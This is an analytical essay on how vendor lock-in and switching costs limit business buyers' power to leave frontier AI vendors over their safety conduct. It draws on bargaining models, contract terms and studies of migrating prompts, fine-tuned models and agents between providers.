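# Vendor lock-in, switching costs and AI buyers' power to leave a vendor over its safety conduct

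## Termination rights, switching costs and credible threats to leave

Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave because switching would cost too much. Economists have mostly studied its effect on price, since a supplier can charge more to a customer who cannot easily go elsewhere. Lock-in can also protect a supplier from losing customers who object to its conduct. This matters for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models on sale, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. A company that builds its products or daily work around one of them may find it hard to switch to another.

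The vendor in this market is the company that develops a model and sells access to it, directly or through a cloud provider. Its safety conduct is how it develops, tests, secures and releases its models, not how well the product works for the buyer. A vendor might skip promised pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, or guard a model so poorly that a thief could copy it, without affecting how the buyer's software runs.

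A buyer may have a contractual right to end the deal over a vendor's safety conduct. This right can check vendors without a regulator, but its force depends on whether the vendor believes the buyer would leave and whether it would care about losing the business.

### What the buyer purchases, and how the contract ends

The buyer of a frontier model normally pays for a service and never holds the model itself. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover the use of API keys (credentials that let a customer's software send requests to a model over the internet) and related tools, documentation and services. An earlier version of those terms gave neither side any rights in the other's intellectual property except those expressly granted. It also allowed Anthropic to change its published prices, with effect no later than 30 days after posting them. The buyer adds prompts (written instructions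 for the model), connections to its databases, tests and staff training, and much of this work suits one model better than another.

A party can end a contract of this kind early either for convenience, which requires no reason, or for cause, which requires a stated breach by the other side. Anthropic's terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, allow both. A customer may terminate for convenience at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Either side may also terminate for the other's material breach by sending a notice that details the breach and allows 30 days to cure it.

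A customer on these standard terms therefore already has the right to leave over safety without proving anything. The for-cause right matters more to a buyer that has promised to spend a minimum amount over several years, since a proven breach may release it from the remaining payments. However, a safety lapse counts only if it breaks the agreement, so a pledge in a vendor's published safety policy may not help the buyer unless the contract incorporates it. The 30-day cure period also suits some lapses poorly, since a vendor that released a model before finishing its tests could finish them within that time while the model stayed in public use.

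The vendor can also withdraw. Another clause that ConductAtlas reproduces lets Anthropic suspend service if, for example, one of its own suppliers cuts off something the service needs, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A buyer therefore has reason to prepare to switch vendors even if it has no concerns about safety.

A contractual right to leave does not by itself make a buyer's threat to leave credible. A threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the buyer's interest once the vendor had ignored it. A company whose customer service runs on one model may be free to terminate tomorrow but would lose a year of work by doing so. The vendor's sales staff can see this about as well as the company can, so they may doubt that it would leave.

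### Exit, voice and the vendor's dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard vocabulary for this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An unhappy customer can stop buying from a firm, which Hirschman called exit, or remain a customer and try to change the firm's behaviour, which he called voice. The buyer of an AI model might use voice by complaining, demanding an outside audit, seeking a new clause at renewal, or signing a joint letter with other customers.

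*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) puts Hirschman's informal argument in mathematical form for citizens and governments, and the structure carries over to buyers and vendors. The game begins after a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can leave and receive *E*, stay silent and receive 0, or complain, which lowers the citizen's payoff by *c*. If the citizen complains, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores the complaint, and an ignored citizen chooses again between leaving and staying. A citizen who stays is worth *L* to the government.

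The solution comes from working backwards. An ignored citizen leaves only if *E* is greater than 0. If it is not, the government can keep both the benefit and the citizen, so complaining would achieve nothing and the citizen stays silent. If *E* is greater than 0, the government has to choose between the benefit, worth 1, and the citizen, worth *L*, and it gives way only if *L* is greater than 1. Influence therefore requires both a citizen who would leave and a government that depends on that citizen. Clark and colleagues show that the first condition, which many writers on bargaining had treated as sufficient, is necessary but not sufficient.

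In the commercial version, the benefit worth 1 is whatever the vendor saves by its unsafe conduct. The analogy is imperfect because the government in the game gains exactly what the citizen loses, whereas a safety lapse can save a vendor a great deal and barely harm the buyer.

In Clark and colleagues' game, a citizen with a very good alternative leaves without complaining, even when a complaint would have worked. Their example is wealthy parents who could force a state school to reform but send their children to private school instead. An AI buyer with an excellent second vendor might likewise leave without complaining, and the first vendor might never learn why. In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit at all, and a government that depends on citizens who could leave does not take it. Those citizens then neither complain nor leave, so nobody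 can observe their power. Silence among a vendor's customers could therefore mean that they are helpless, or that the vendor has already behaved as they wish.

Hirschman thought that voice ought to matter most where leaving is difficult. Clark and colleagues reject this because, in their model of a government and its citizens, a complaint never succeeds if the citizen cannot leave. This result depends partly on the assumption that any harm a complaint does to the government is already done when the government decides how to respond, so it cannot affect the response. The model also leaves out the problem of how citizens organise. Captive customers have more reason to organise than customers who can each leave, and an organised group can keep up the pressure through publicity, lawsuits or calls for regulation until the vendor gives in. Lock-in therefore weakens the influence a buyer gets from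 being able to leave, but does not necessarily make its complaints ineffective. Clark and colleagues also quote Hirschman's later remark that the threat of exit by an important customer "may powerfully reinforce their voice".

### When an alternative changes the bargain

A buyer's outside option is the best arrangement it could have if it left its present vendor. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the prediction that this option affects the final deal only if the bargainer would actually go elsewhere. They derived the prediction from an analysis of optimal play in a model of the bargaining process. In their experiment, it performed well against the conventional prediction that every improvement in the option wins the bargainer a slightly better deal.

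A hypothetical example shows how far apart the predictions are. Two equally patient parties are dividing $100, and would take $50 each if neither had an alternative. One of them then receives an outside offer of $30. Under the conventional method, that party gets $30 plus half of the remaining $70, for a total of $65. Under the strategic analysis, the division stays at $50 each, because the other side knows that the party would not give up $50 to take $30. If the outside offer were $60, the threat to leave would be credible, and the other side would have to concede $60, just enough to keep the party from leaving.

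The existence of competent rival models therefore gives an AI buyer no leverage by itself. Moving to a rival, including the costs of the move, has to be better for the buyer than staying with the vendor as it is. A buyer could spend heavily on making its software portable, halve its switching cost, and still have no more influence than before if staying remained the better choice. Real bargaining is less clear-cut, because a vendor can only estimate a buyer's costs and may make concessions to a customer who might be bluffing. Even so, the vendor has to judge whether the buyer would leave, and the presence of other vendors on the market is weak evidence of that.

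### How a buyer loses its alternatives

A buyer that has good alternatives when it signs a contract can have poor ones later. In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that buyers face switching costs when they will purchase a product repeatedly and would find it costly to change sellers. Buyers and sellers in these markets are trading a long stream of goods, but their contracts often cover only the present. Firms compete hard to win a customer and then hold something close to a monopoly over that customer. Farrell and Klemperer call the resulting price pattern "bargain-then-ripoff", in which sellers charge low prices to attract buyers and high prices once those buyers depend on them.

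The economist Oliver Williamson called this change in the relationship the "fundamental transformation". Several suppliers bid on equal terms, but the winner then has an advantage over the others because it owns or controls assets specific to the deal. Economists call it hold-up when one side uses such an advantage to extract better terms after the other has invested. With AI, the buyer makes much of the investment itself. Every prompt it tunes to one model, every fine-tuned model (one trained further on the buyer's examples) and every staff routine built around one product makes the relationship more valuable and leaving more expensive.

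How strongly switching costs bind AI buyers is an empirical question. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, a theoretical paper on competition among AI providers, Besanson (2026) assumes, but does not measure, that architecture, accumulated data and model-specific tooling leave many business customers dependent on a single provider even though several compete in the market. Besanson adds that software that routes requests among several models may lower switching costs over time, and that the assumption fits best where a product relies on one model's particular features or on fine-tuning.

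Hold-up need not leave the buyer worse off overall. Farrell and Klemperer note that competition for new customers can lead vendors to give up their later profits in advance through a low opening price, and that it can be efficient to accept hold-up and compensate the likely victim at the start. They add that this often fails even for prices. It has a further defect for safety conduct, because a discount at signing can compensate the buyer for a later price rise but does not compensate the people whom careless testing or weak security might hurt.

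### Three conditions for leverage over safety

Taken together, these arguments give three conditions that a buyer must meet before the possibility of its leaving can change a vendor's safety conduct:

1. The buyer would rather leave than tolerate the breach.
2. The vendor would lose more from departures than the change in conduct would cost it.
3. The buyer can detect the breach and has a safer place to go.

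A simple formula captures the first. Leaving is rational if

***B* > *A* × *T* + *S***

where *B* is the value the buyer puts on escaping the breach, *A* is the yearly advantage of the present vendor over its best rival, *T* is the number of years remaining on the contract, and *S* is the one-off cost of switching. The advantage *A* is net of price, so a rival that is slightly worse but much cheaper may leave *A* at zero or below.

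Suppose a buyer pays a vendor $5 million a year under a contract with two years left. The vendor's model is worth $1 million a year more to the buyer than the best rival's. Switching would cost $4 million for rewriting prompts, rebuilding fine-tuned models and retesting everything that depends on them. Staying is therefore worth 1 × 2 + 4 = $6 million, and the threat to leave is credible only if the buyer values escaping the vendor's breach at more than that. Before the buyer built anything around the model, this threshold would have been $2 million, and its own investment added the other $4 million.

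This sum excludes the $5 million fee because the buyer would also pay a rival for the service. Without a right to terminate, the buyer would owe $10 million for the two remaining years of a service it no longer used, and the threshold would rise from $6 million to $16 million. The termination right is therefore worth $10 million in this example, but a clause that only permits the buyer to leave cannot reduce the remaining $6 million.

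A buyer that already planned to change vendors when the contract ended would pay the $4 million anyway, so leaving early costs it only about $2 million in lost performance. A buyer that expects to use the same system for ten years should count the vendor's advantage over all ten, whatever the contract's length. A buyer can also reduce *S* in advance by keeping a second vendor ready to use, but it pays for this every year whether or not a breach occurs.

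### What the departure costs the vendor

Suppose the invented buyer values escape at more than $6 million and the vendor knows it. If the vendor keeps half of its revenue as profit after the direct costs of serving the buyer, losing this buyer costs it $5 million over the two years. If the safer conduct, perhaps a delayed release or an improvement in security, would cost the vendor $100 million, it would rather lose the buyer. The change pays only if more than twenty such buyers would otherwise leave, and each of them would have to value escape above its own equivalent of the $6 million threshold.

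The number of departures needed could be lower or higher than twenty, depending on the assumptions. Clark and colleagues value a loyal citizen at the present value of all that citizen's future contributions, and the same reasoning suggests counting the revenue a buyer would have brought in after its current contract ended. If each buyer would have renewed for another two years on the same terms, its departure costs the vendor $10 million and ten departures are enough. A departure that makes the news might also frighten off other customers or investors, so losing one prominent buyer could hurt the vendor as much as losing several others. But a vendor short of computing capacity may have other customers waiting. If it can immediately resell the capacity the departing buyer had used, it loses little beyond the cost of signing up the replacement.

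A buyer's leverage therefore depends less on the absolute size of its account than on how much the vendor needs the revenue. A $5 million account may be vital to a small supplier but trivial to a vendor with billions in revenue. The cost of the requested change matters just as much. A buyer that could never persuade a vendor to postpone a major release might still persuade it to publish a test report, which costs the vendor much less.

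### Detecting a breach, and somewhere safer to go

A buyer can see a price rise on the invoice and notice a drop in quality by using the product, but most safety conduct happens out of its sight. The buyer sees the model's responses to its requests, but not the training, the internal test results or the security of the vendor's systems. It has to rely on the vendor's own disclosures, outside evaluators, journalists or staff who speak up. If the buyer has no way to discover a breach, a right to terminate for it gives the vendor no reason to behave differently, however easy it is to leave. Rights to information or audit may therefore be worth more to a buyer than a more generous termination clause.

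The alternative must also be better on the point in dispute. Hirschman discussed a market in which a few carmakers all sell unsafe cars, where customers switching between them would put little pressure on any of them. Frontier AI also has few vendors, and if they run similar risks for similar competitive reasons, *B* shrinks. Suppose that switching to the best rival would remove only half of the danger that concerns the invented buyer. Removing all of the danger would then have to be worth more than $12 million to the buyer to justify the switch, because switching delivers only half of that value. The buyer could instead stop using frontier models or turn to a less capable one, but it would give up more performance, and *A* would rise.

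### Harm that falls on other people

*B* is easiest to estimate when the buyer itself is the victim. If a vendor's weak security exposes the buyer's confidential records, the buyer can estimate its losses and compare them with $6 million. But many of the dangers people worry about with frontier models fall mainly on others. If criminals misuse a model that its vendor released without proper tests, the victims may have no connection with the vendor's business customers, for whom the model still works well. *B* is then close to zero for a purely self-interested buyer, and no plausible reduction in switching costs makes leaving rational unless the rival is about as good.

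Some buyers care about other people as well as themselves. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) analyse what happens when some consumers and investors care about the harm that companies do to the public. Each person in their model gives the welfare of others a weight between 0 and 1. For example, a doctor is deciding whether to get a vaccination that costs 30, benefits the doctor by 20 and benefits other people by 100. The doctor accepts it if the weight is above 0.1.

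One buyer's departure from an AI vendor protects other people only if it leads the vendor to change its conduct, whereas the doctor's single vaccination protects them whatever anyone else does. If the vendor's practices do $200 million of harm to outsiders and none to the invented buyer, the $100 million change is well worth making for society. Leaving would cost the buyer $6 million. If its departure were certain to tip the vendor, leaving would be justified for a buyer that weighed outsiders' losses at just over 0.03 of its own. If the departure has only a one-in-twenty chance of tipping the vendor, the expected benefit to outsiders is $10 million, and the weight must be more than 0.6. If the buyer expects too few others to follow for the vendor to change, no weight is high enough to justify leaving.

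This is the free-rider problem, and it leads Broccardo and colleagues to a pessimistic view of boycotts. In their model, only people whose concern for others exceeds a cutoff take part. Unless the most concerned are willing to bear most of the clean-up cost themselves, the only stable outcome is that nobody boycotts and no firm reforms. Selfish customers also offset part of any boycott by buying more of what others avoid. The model reaches these results even though its assumptions favor boycotts: boycotters can commit to leaving, and everyone knows who has left.

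Broccardo and colleagues are much more hopeful about voice, but their reason does not extend to customers. They model voice as a binding shareholder vote on the company's conduct. A shareholder with a small stake in each of many companies loses almost nothing by voting for the cleaner choice, so that choice wins if a majority cares even slightly about others. An AI vendor's customers have no such vote, and the paper does not analyze customer complaints.

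A buyer may still have other reasons to take harm to outsiders into account. It may fear lawsuits, regulators or its own customers' anger if the public associates it with a reckless vendor, and any of these would make it bear part of the outsiders' loss. Some buyers may also refuse on principle to deal with a vendor, whether or not their refusal changes anything. Broccardo and colleagues mention the Philadelphia Quakers, who in 1758 required their members to give up slaveholding on moral grounds, not because they had calculated the effects. A buyer with such a conviction might well leave even at a cost of $6 million, but the vendor would still compare the $5 million it loses with the $100 million it saves.

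## Moving prompts, fine-tuned models and agents to another vendor

The invented buyer's switching cost of $4 million covers several kinds of work, some much easier to reduce than others. Suppose the company spends its $5 million a year on a single customer-service application. Its prompts contain instructions for the vendor's model to answer questions from company documents. A fine-tuned model sorts incoming messages by subject and urgency. An agent looks up orders and issues refunds by calling the company's own software. The company also relies on tests that every change must pass, approvals from its security and legal teams, and what several hundred staff have learned about what the system does well and badly. To leave the vendor, it would have to move or replace all of this.

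### Forced migration when a vendor retires a model

Few companies publish accounts of leaving a vendor, but every buyer eventually has to replace a model because vendors shut old ones down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. For previews, it may give only about two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. After the shutdown date, requests to the model fail, and the buyer cannot keep running it as it could with ordinary software.

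These shutdowns show how much work it takes to move different applications off a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Kim matched 5,139 changes to official retirement notices and measured 3,931 of them in detail. Applications that only sent prompts needed very little editing, while those with more built around the model needed far more.

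| What the application used | Changes studied | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from a document store | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| A fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The figure for fine-tuned models rests on few cases. Two people who checked a sample of 300 changes agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Among those, prompt-only applications needed about 7 lines of changes, and the three heavier kinds needed between 224 and 411. Line counts also leave out the time developers spend on testing. Most of these developers stayed with the same vendor, so they avoided some of the work of changing vendors.

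Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, although fewer than half of those late changes were repairs to a broken application. Migrations tended to happen earlier when the vendor gave longer notice. After notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 13% of those from OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents that OpenAI closed after a year's notice.

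A model's retirement should make it easier to leave a vendor, because the buyer has to adapt and retest its application anyway. If moving to the same vendor's next model would cost the invented buyer $1.5 million, leaving costs only $2.5 million more than staying, so its threshold for leaving over a safety breach falls from $6 million to $4.5 million. But among the changes that named a new model, Kim found that only 8% moved to a different provider, while another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Developers whose application had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest. Their code does not show whether they were locked in or content with the successor model.

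### Prompts

A prompt that works well on one model can work less well on another, because vendors train their models on different text and reward different kinds of answers. They also use different markers to separate instructions, user messages and tool results. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss as the gap between a new model's score with the old model's prompt and its score with the best prompt found for it.

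One test used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and counted an answer as correct only if the model's first program worked. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.27% with a prompt written for the company's earlier GPT-4o and 98.37% with a prompt tuned to o3. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 68.70% with a prompt tuned to GPT-5 and 79.47% with its own prompt. GPT-5 scored only 2.44 points lower with Llama's prompt than with its own.

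A buyer, however, will compare the new system with the one it is leaving, and GPT-4o itself had scored 91.10% on HumanEval. Moving to o3 with the same prompt would therefore have produced a slightly better system, though adapting the prompt would have improved it further. On CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, GPT-4o solved 5.45%. With GPT-4o's prompt, o3 solved 48.61%, and it solved 56.36% after Wang and colleagues adapted the prompt. Moving from GPT-4o to Llama, by contrast, lowered the HumanEval score from 91.10% to 68.70%. Poor transfer thus hurts buyers most when the safer vendor has the weaker model, because they have to spend more on rewriting prompts and still accept worse results.

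Tuned prompts also vary in how well they work on other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used automatic methods to improve eight models' prompts for solving chess puzzles. They then tested the best prompt from each of seven models on the other seven. Compared with a one-sentence instruction to find the best move, these prompts raised accuracy in 31 of the 49 pairings, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt made five of the seven other models less accurate. A prompt tuned to Jev 1.13, a much weaker system that picks from a list of legal moves, helped all seven.

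Results on other tasks are similarly mixed. In a test of whether one statement follows from another, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average and left about 90% of individual answers unchanged. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts to the shortest versions that still worked, and those made for one of Google's small Gemma models scored an average of 96.7% on five other models. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tested prompts tuned for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. They usually beat the untuned originals, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse. These losses are small enough for many businesses to accept, and a buyer can discard a borrowed prompt that makes results worse.

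The best evidence from a working business also suggests that prompts are a modest obstacle. Verint, a company that sells customer-service software, had to replace Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint tested models from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly with the original prompt, and chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the main replacement. The paper estimates that Qwen3-32B answered Verint's own test questions correctly about 10 percentage points more often than the old model, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16 points. It concludes that the old prompt "generalizes surprisingly well". The comparison favored the replacements, however, because Claude 3 Haiku was an old, small model.

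Output format caused more trouble than wording. Verint's software requires answers in XML, which marks each part of a text with tags. Two open models from OpenAI could not produce it consistently, so Verint rejected them before testing their accuracy. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the engineers added examples of correct output to the prompt. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* also reports that, across several model families, instructions about meaning transferred reliably but rules about output structure and vendor-specific formatting needed changes.

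Tursio, another software company, took a couple of months to migrate its prompts the first time, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). Once it had a set of tests and a fixed procedure, a migration took a couple of weeks. A buyer leaving over a safety breach should therefore expect its first move to be the slowest, even if each prompt needs only small changes.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. A buyer that switches vendors can take its training examples, such as thousands of past messages labeled with the correct category, if it saved them. It usually cannot take the trained weights, because the vendor of a closed model would have to hand over the model itself. Many fine-tuning methods store only the changes to the original weights, and these are useless without the original model.

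A fine-tuned model lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the underlying model in service. Under OpenAI's terms, fine-tuned versions shut down on the same schedule as their base models. OpenAI has scheduled two widely used versions of GPT-4o for shutdown on January 14, 2027, so a company with a fine-tuned version of either must replace it by then, even if it has no complaint about OpenAI.

A company may not be able to replace a fine-tuned OpenAI model with another one. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped new customers from training models on its self-serve platform, and in July it excluded existing customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start training jobs. They can keep using the models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the base models.

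Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, has kept fine-tuning available for longer. It announced that existing customers could continue to train gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini there (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft retires fine-tuned models in two phases, ending training first and use of the trained models later. This can help a buyer that wants more time, but not one that objects to OpenAI's safety conduct, because Microsoft would be running the same OpenAI model.

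To leave OpenAI altogether, the buyer would have to choose a new model that it can fine-tune, convert its examples to the new format, train the model and compare its results with the old model's. If staff chose many of the examples to correct the old model's frequent mistakes, the new model may need different ones. The buyer could instead fine-tune an open model and keep the weights, which would avoid repeating this work at the next move, but it would then have to run the model itself or pay a hosting company to do so.

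Relying on the vendor's servers also exposes a buyer to outages. In February 2026 a developer reported in *Gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini family fine-tuned models failing* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, that every request to the company's fine-tuned models had begun to fail while the ordinary models kept working. An affected company could fall back on the ordinary model, but it could not run its fine-tuned version elsewhere.

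### Agents, tools and memory

An agent depends on its model in more ways than a prompt does. Before the invented buyer's agent can issue a refund, the developer has to describe the refund tool and its inputs in a form the model can use. The model then replies with a structured request containing the tool's name, an order number and an amount. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which selects the next step. Vendors use different formats for these exchanges, so a harness written for one model usually needs an adapter to work with another.

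The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data. The owner of a tool writes one program, called a server, which lists the tool's functions and accepts requests in the standard form. Any application that supports the protocol can then use the tool, whichever model it runs on. Connecting ten tools to three vendors' products could take 30 connectors without a standard, but takes ten servers if all three products support the protocol. If the buyer in the example changes vendors, it can keep its refund server as it is.

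*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) accepts that the protocol lowers switching costs but argues that other costs may be rising. The products that connect to these servers still differ in how they choose models, check users' identities and present results. Vendors also offer memory services, which store what an agent has learned about customers or earlier tasks, and hosted stores that index a company's documents for search. The more a buyer keeps in them, the more it has to export and rebuild when it leaves. The paper concludes that switching can become harder even while the price of using a model falls.

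Their survey does not measure these costs, but the mechanism is plausible. A document index, for example, represents each passage as a list of numbers calculated by one particular model. Another vendor's model produces different numbers, so the buyer has to process all its documents again. If it has kept the documents, this mostly takes computer time. An agent's memory is harder to recreate if the vendor holds the only copy. The buyer's loss therefore depends partly on its earlier choices. A buyer that stored the agent's memory as ordinary text in its own database could give that text to any model.

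However, the new model may not use the text in the same way. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved agents with stored state among three models, GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek, and measured how often they complied after being pressured. The rates ranged from 93.8% to 97.1%, and changing the model shifted them by at most 3.3 points. Agents that moved to Gemma, the model most responsive to the stored state, stayed closer to their earlier behavior, while agents that moved to GLM behaved more like GLM without any stored state. A buyer may therefore need to retest how its agent behaves even if it exports the agent's memory perfectly.

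Some buyers also let the vendor run the orchestration, the logic that decides which step comes next and which agent takes it. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, its product for assembling agents, and its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026. It told customers to move the prompts into their own code, where they are easier to take to another vendor. Both replacements it suggested for Agent Builder were OpenAI products. A customer that wanted to leave OpenAI would have had to rebuild the agent's logic elsewhere.

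Experiments that swapped only the model inside a harness suggest that a harness can make a move less damaging. Wang and colleagues used MapCoder, a harness in which four agents recall similar problems, plan a solution, write the program and fix its errors. With GPT-4o in all four roles, it solved 92.68% of the HumanEval problems. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B in every role, with the prompts unchanged, reduced the score to 87.59%. Without the harness, the same switch lowered the score on these problems by about 22 points. The planning and debugging steps probably compensated for much of the difference between the models. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 instead raised the harness's score to 94.51%.

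Adapting prompts to the new model helped more on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues tuned a prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, then used it with o3 in the mini-SWE-agent harness. With the prompt adapted to o3, the model solved 27% more problems than with the prompt unchanged. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, adapting a GPT-4o prompt to o3 improved results by 39% in relative terms. The unadapted prompt did no better on o3 than the harness's default prompt. Both harnesses still worked with the new model, but the earlier tuning had lost some or all of its value.

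### Moving a long history

A conversation or agent task can build up a long history, which the application normally sends to the model in full with each new request. Vendors often cache this history, keeping the results of their earlier calculations for a while so that they don't have to process it from scratch every time. They charge much less for cached text. He et al. report that Anthropic charges 10% of its normal input price for it, and argue that caching can keep customers from leaving because a new vendor has no cache of their work.

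Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured what a customer would pay to move. They sent the same histories to a DeepSeek model that had already cached them and to one of Alibaba's Qwen models that had not. The histories were 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments vendors use to measure and price text). They put a unique marker in every sentence so that Qwen could not reuse text from an earlier round.

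The extra cost of moving from DeepSeek to Qwen came from losing DeepSeek's cache. The first request to Qwen cost 1,225% more than the same request to DeepSeek with its cache at 10,000 tokens, and 2,529% more at 200,000 tokens. When Lu and colleagues compared Qwen with DeepSeek without a cache, the request to Qwen cost 47% less at the shorter length and 44% less at the longer one.

The large percentages therefore measure how much the cache saves. The same results imply that a customer who stayed with DeepSeek but lost its cache would have paid about 47 times the cached price for the longest history, compared with 26 times for moving to Qwen. Qwen charged newcomers its normal price for text it had not seen before, and it could cache a history once it had processed it. The result also reflects differences in how the vendors count and price tokens, since Qwen divided the same text into about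 1.4 times as many tokens and charged a different price per token.

Moving conversation histories also costs little. At the Qwen list price that Lu and colleagues give, processing the longest history once costs roughly three cents, so moving 100,000 such histories would cost about $3,000. A frontier model might cost many times more per token, but few customer-service conversations come close to 200,000 tokens, and a company could let its current conversations finish with the old vendor and start new ones with the next. Qwen was also slower. With the longest history cached, it took 41.4 seconds to begin its answer, while DeepSeek took 1.5. A buyer would face that delay on every request after the move, so it should be counted in the present vendor's yearly advantage rather than in the one-off cost of switching.

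### Tests, approvals and staff

Once the new system runs, the company has to decide whether it is good enough to replace the old one, and an average score can be misleading. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. GPT-5.5 had higher average scores than GPT-5.4 in all three subjects tested, which were general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions in each subject, GPT-5.5 was reliably worse, with a chance of answering correctly at least 20 percentage points lower.

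For the hypothetical buyer, those questions might include how to handle a particular kind of refund. If the buyer's rules forbid any important task from getting worse, it can't approve the change on a better average alone. Xu and Wu tested only upgrades within one vendor's range. A move between vendors might well change more answers.

The measured difference between two models also depends on how strictly a test scores format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points when answers had to match the required format exactly, but by only 0.04 points when small differences were allowed. A customer reading the answers might have noticed nothing, while a program that expected exact output could have failed. The buyer can sometimes avoid such failures by making its software accept small differences in format, which is cheaper than changing the model's behavior.

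Testing also takes people's time. At Verint, three assessors jointly judged 146 answers so that Casey and colleagues could check their automatic graders. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also about 38% of the wrong ones. Casey and colleagues used the human judgments to correct for these errors. A buyer that relied on the grader alone could have approved a system that made many more mistakes than its score suggested.

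Before this testing began, Verint's internal review had eliminated many candidates after considering bias, privacy, licensing, cost and whether each model was available in every region where Verint had customers. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers of the final five, but it cost more and was not available everywhere. Verint chose two replacements because Qwen3-32B could not process files and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite could not serve every region. A buyer has to test and maintain each extra model. A bank or hospital may also face further checks by its regulator, and a military buyer may have to certify the whole system again.

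None of these studies measured how long staff need to adjust. Customer-service staff had used Verint's system for more than two years, and Verint rejected answers in an unfamiliar style, such as ones beginning with "according to my sources". The invented buyer's staff have similarly learned which answers to trust and which to check. A new model may make fewer mistakes overall but in unfamiliar places, so the buyer might need extra supervision for several weeks.

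Committed spending, which the $4 million excludes, can also keep a buyer with a vendor. If the hypothetical buyer has a right to terminate over a safety breach, it can avoid the remaining fees, as in the earlier calculation. If it committed the money to a cloud provider that sells several vendors' models, it may be able to spend that money on a rival's model without terminating the contract. It would not have that option if it had made the commitment directly to the model's developer.

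### How much of the work AI can do

Some of these costs may be falling quickly. The largest losses from moving prompts came from tests on models that are now old. OpenAI is due to shut down o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o about a month later. If newer models need less tuning, a buyer loses less by leaving. Newer models can also rewrite prompts and code, work that engineers once did.

The evidence that better models need less tuning is mixed. In the chess experiment, Lesort and colleagues found no significant gain from tuning for four of the eight models. Two of the four, GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark, had the highest scores before tuning, which fits the theory. But GPT-4o Mini had the lowest score and did not improve significantly either. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started third, gained 7.6 percentage points from tuning and overtook both leaders. A buyer that compared the top three models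 with a simple prompt would have chosen the wrong one for this task.

It is also unclear whether companies still need fine-tuning. Tessl, a software company, links OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning to the view that frontier models reduce the need for it. But OpenAI may have had other commercial reasons, and its decision is weak evidence of what customers want. When Microsoft extended the same service for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had sent trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of them. A buyer could test a newer model with a good prompt before paying to train a replacement. If that model does well enough without fine-tuning, the buyer avoids this part of the switching cost.

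The evidence that AI can do much of the rewriting is stronger. On a task with 128,000 labeled examples, *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* found that automatic translation of prompts matched the work of human experts and cut manual revision by 97%. The computing cost can be small. Lesort and colleagues spent about $800 on their whole chess study, including 141 rounds of automatic tuning. OpenAI offers a tool that lets its coding agent, Codex, move a customer's project to a replacement model that OpenAI recommends, but it recommends only its own models.

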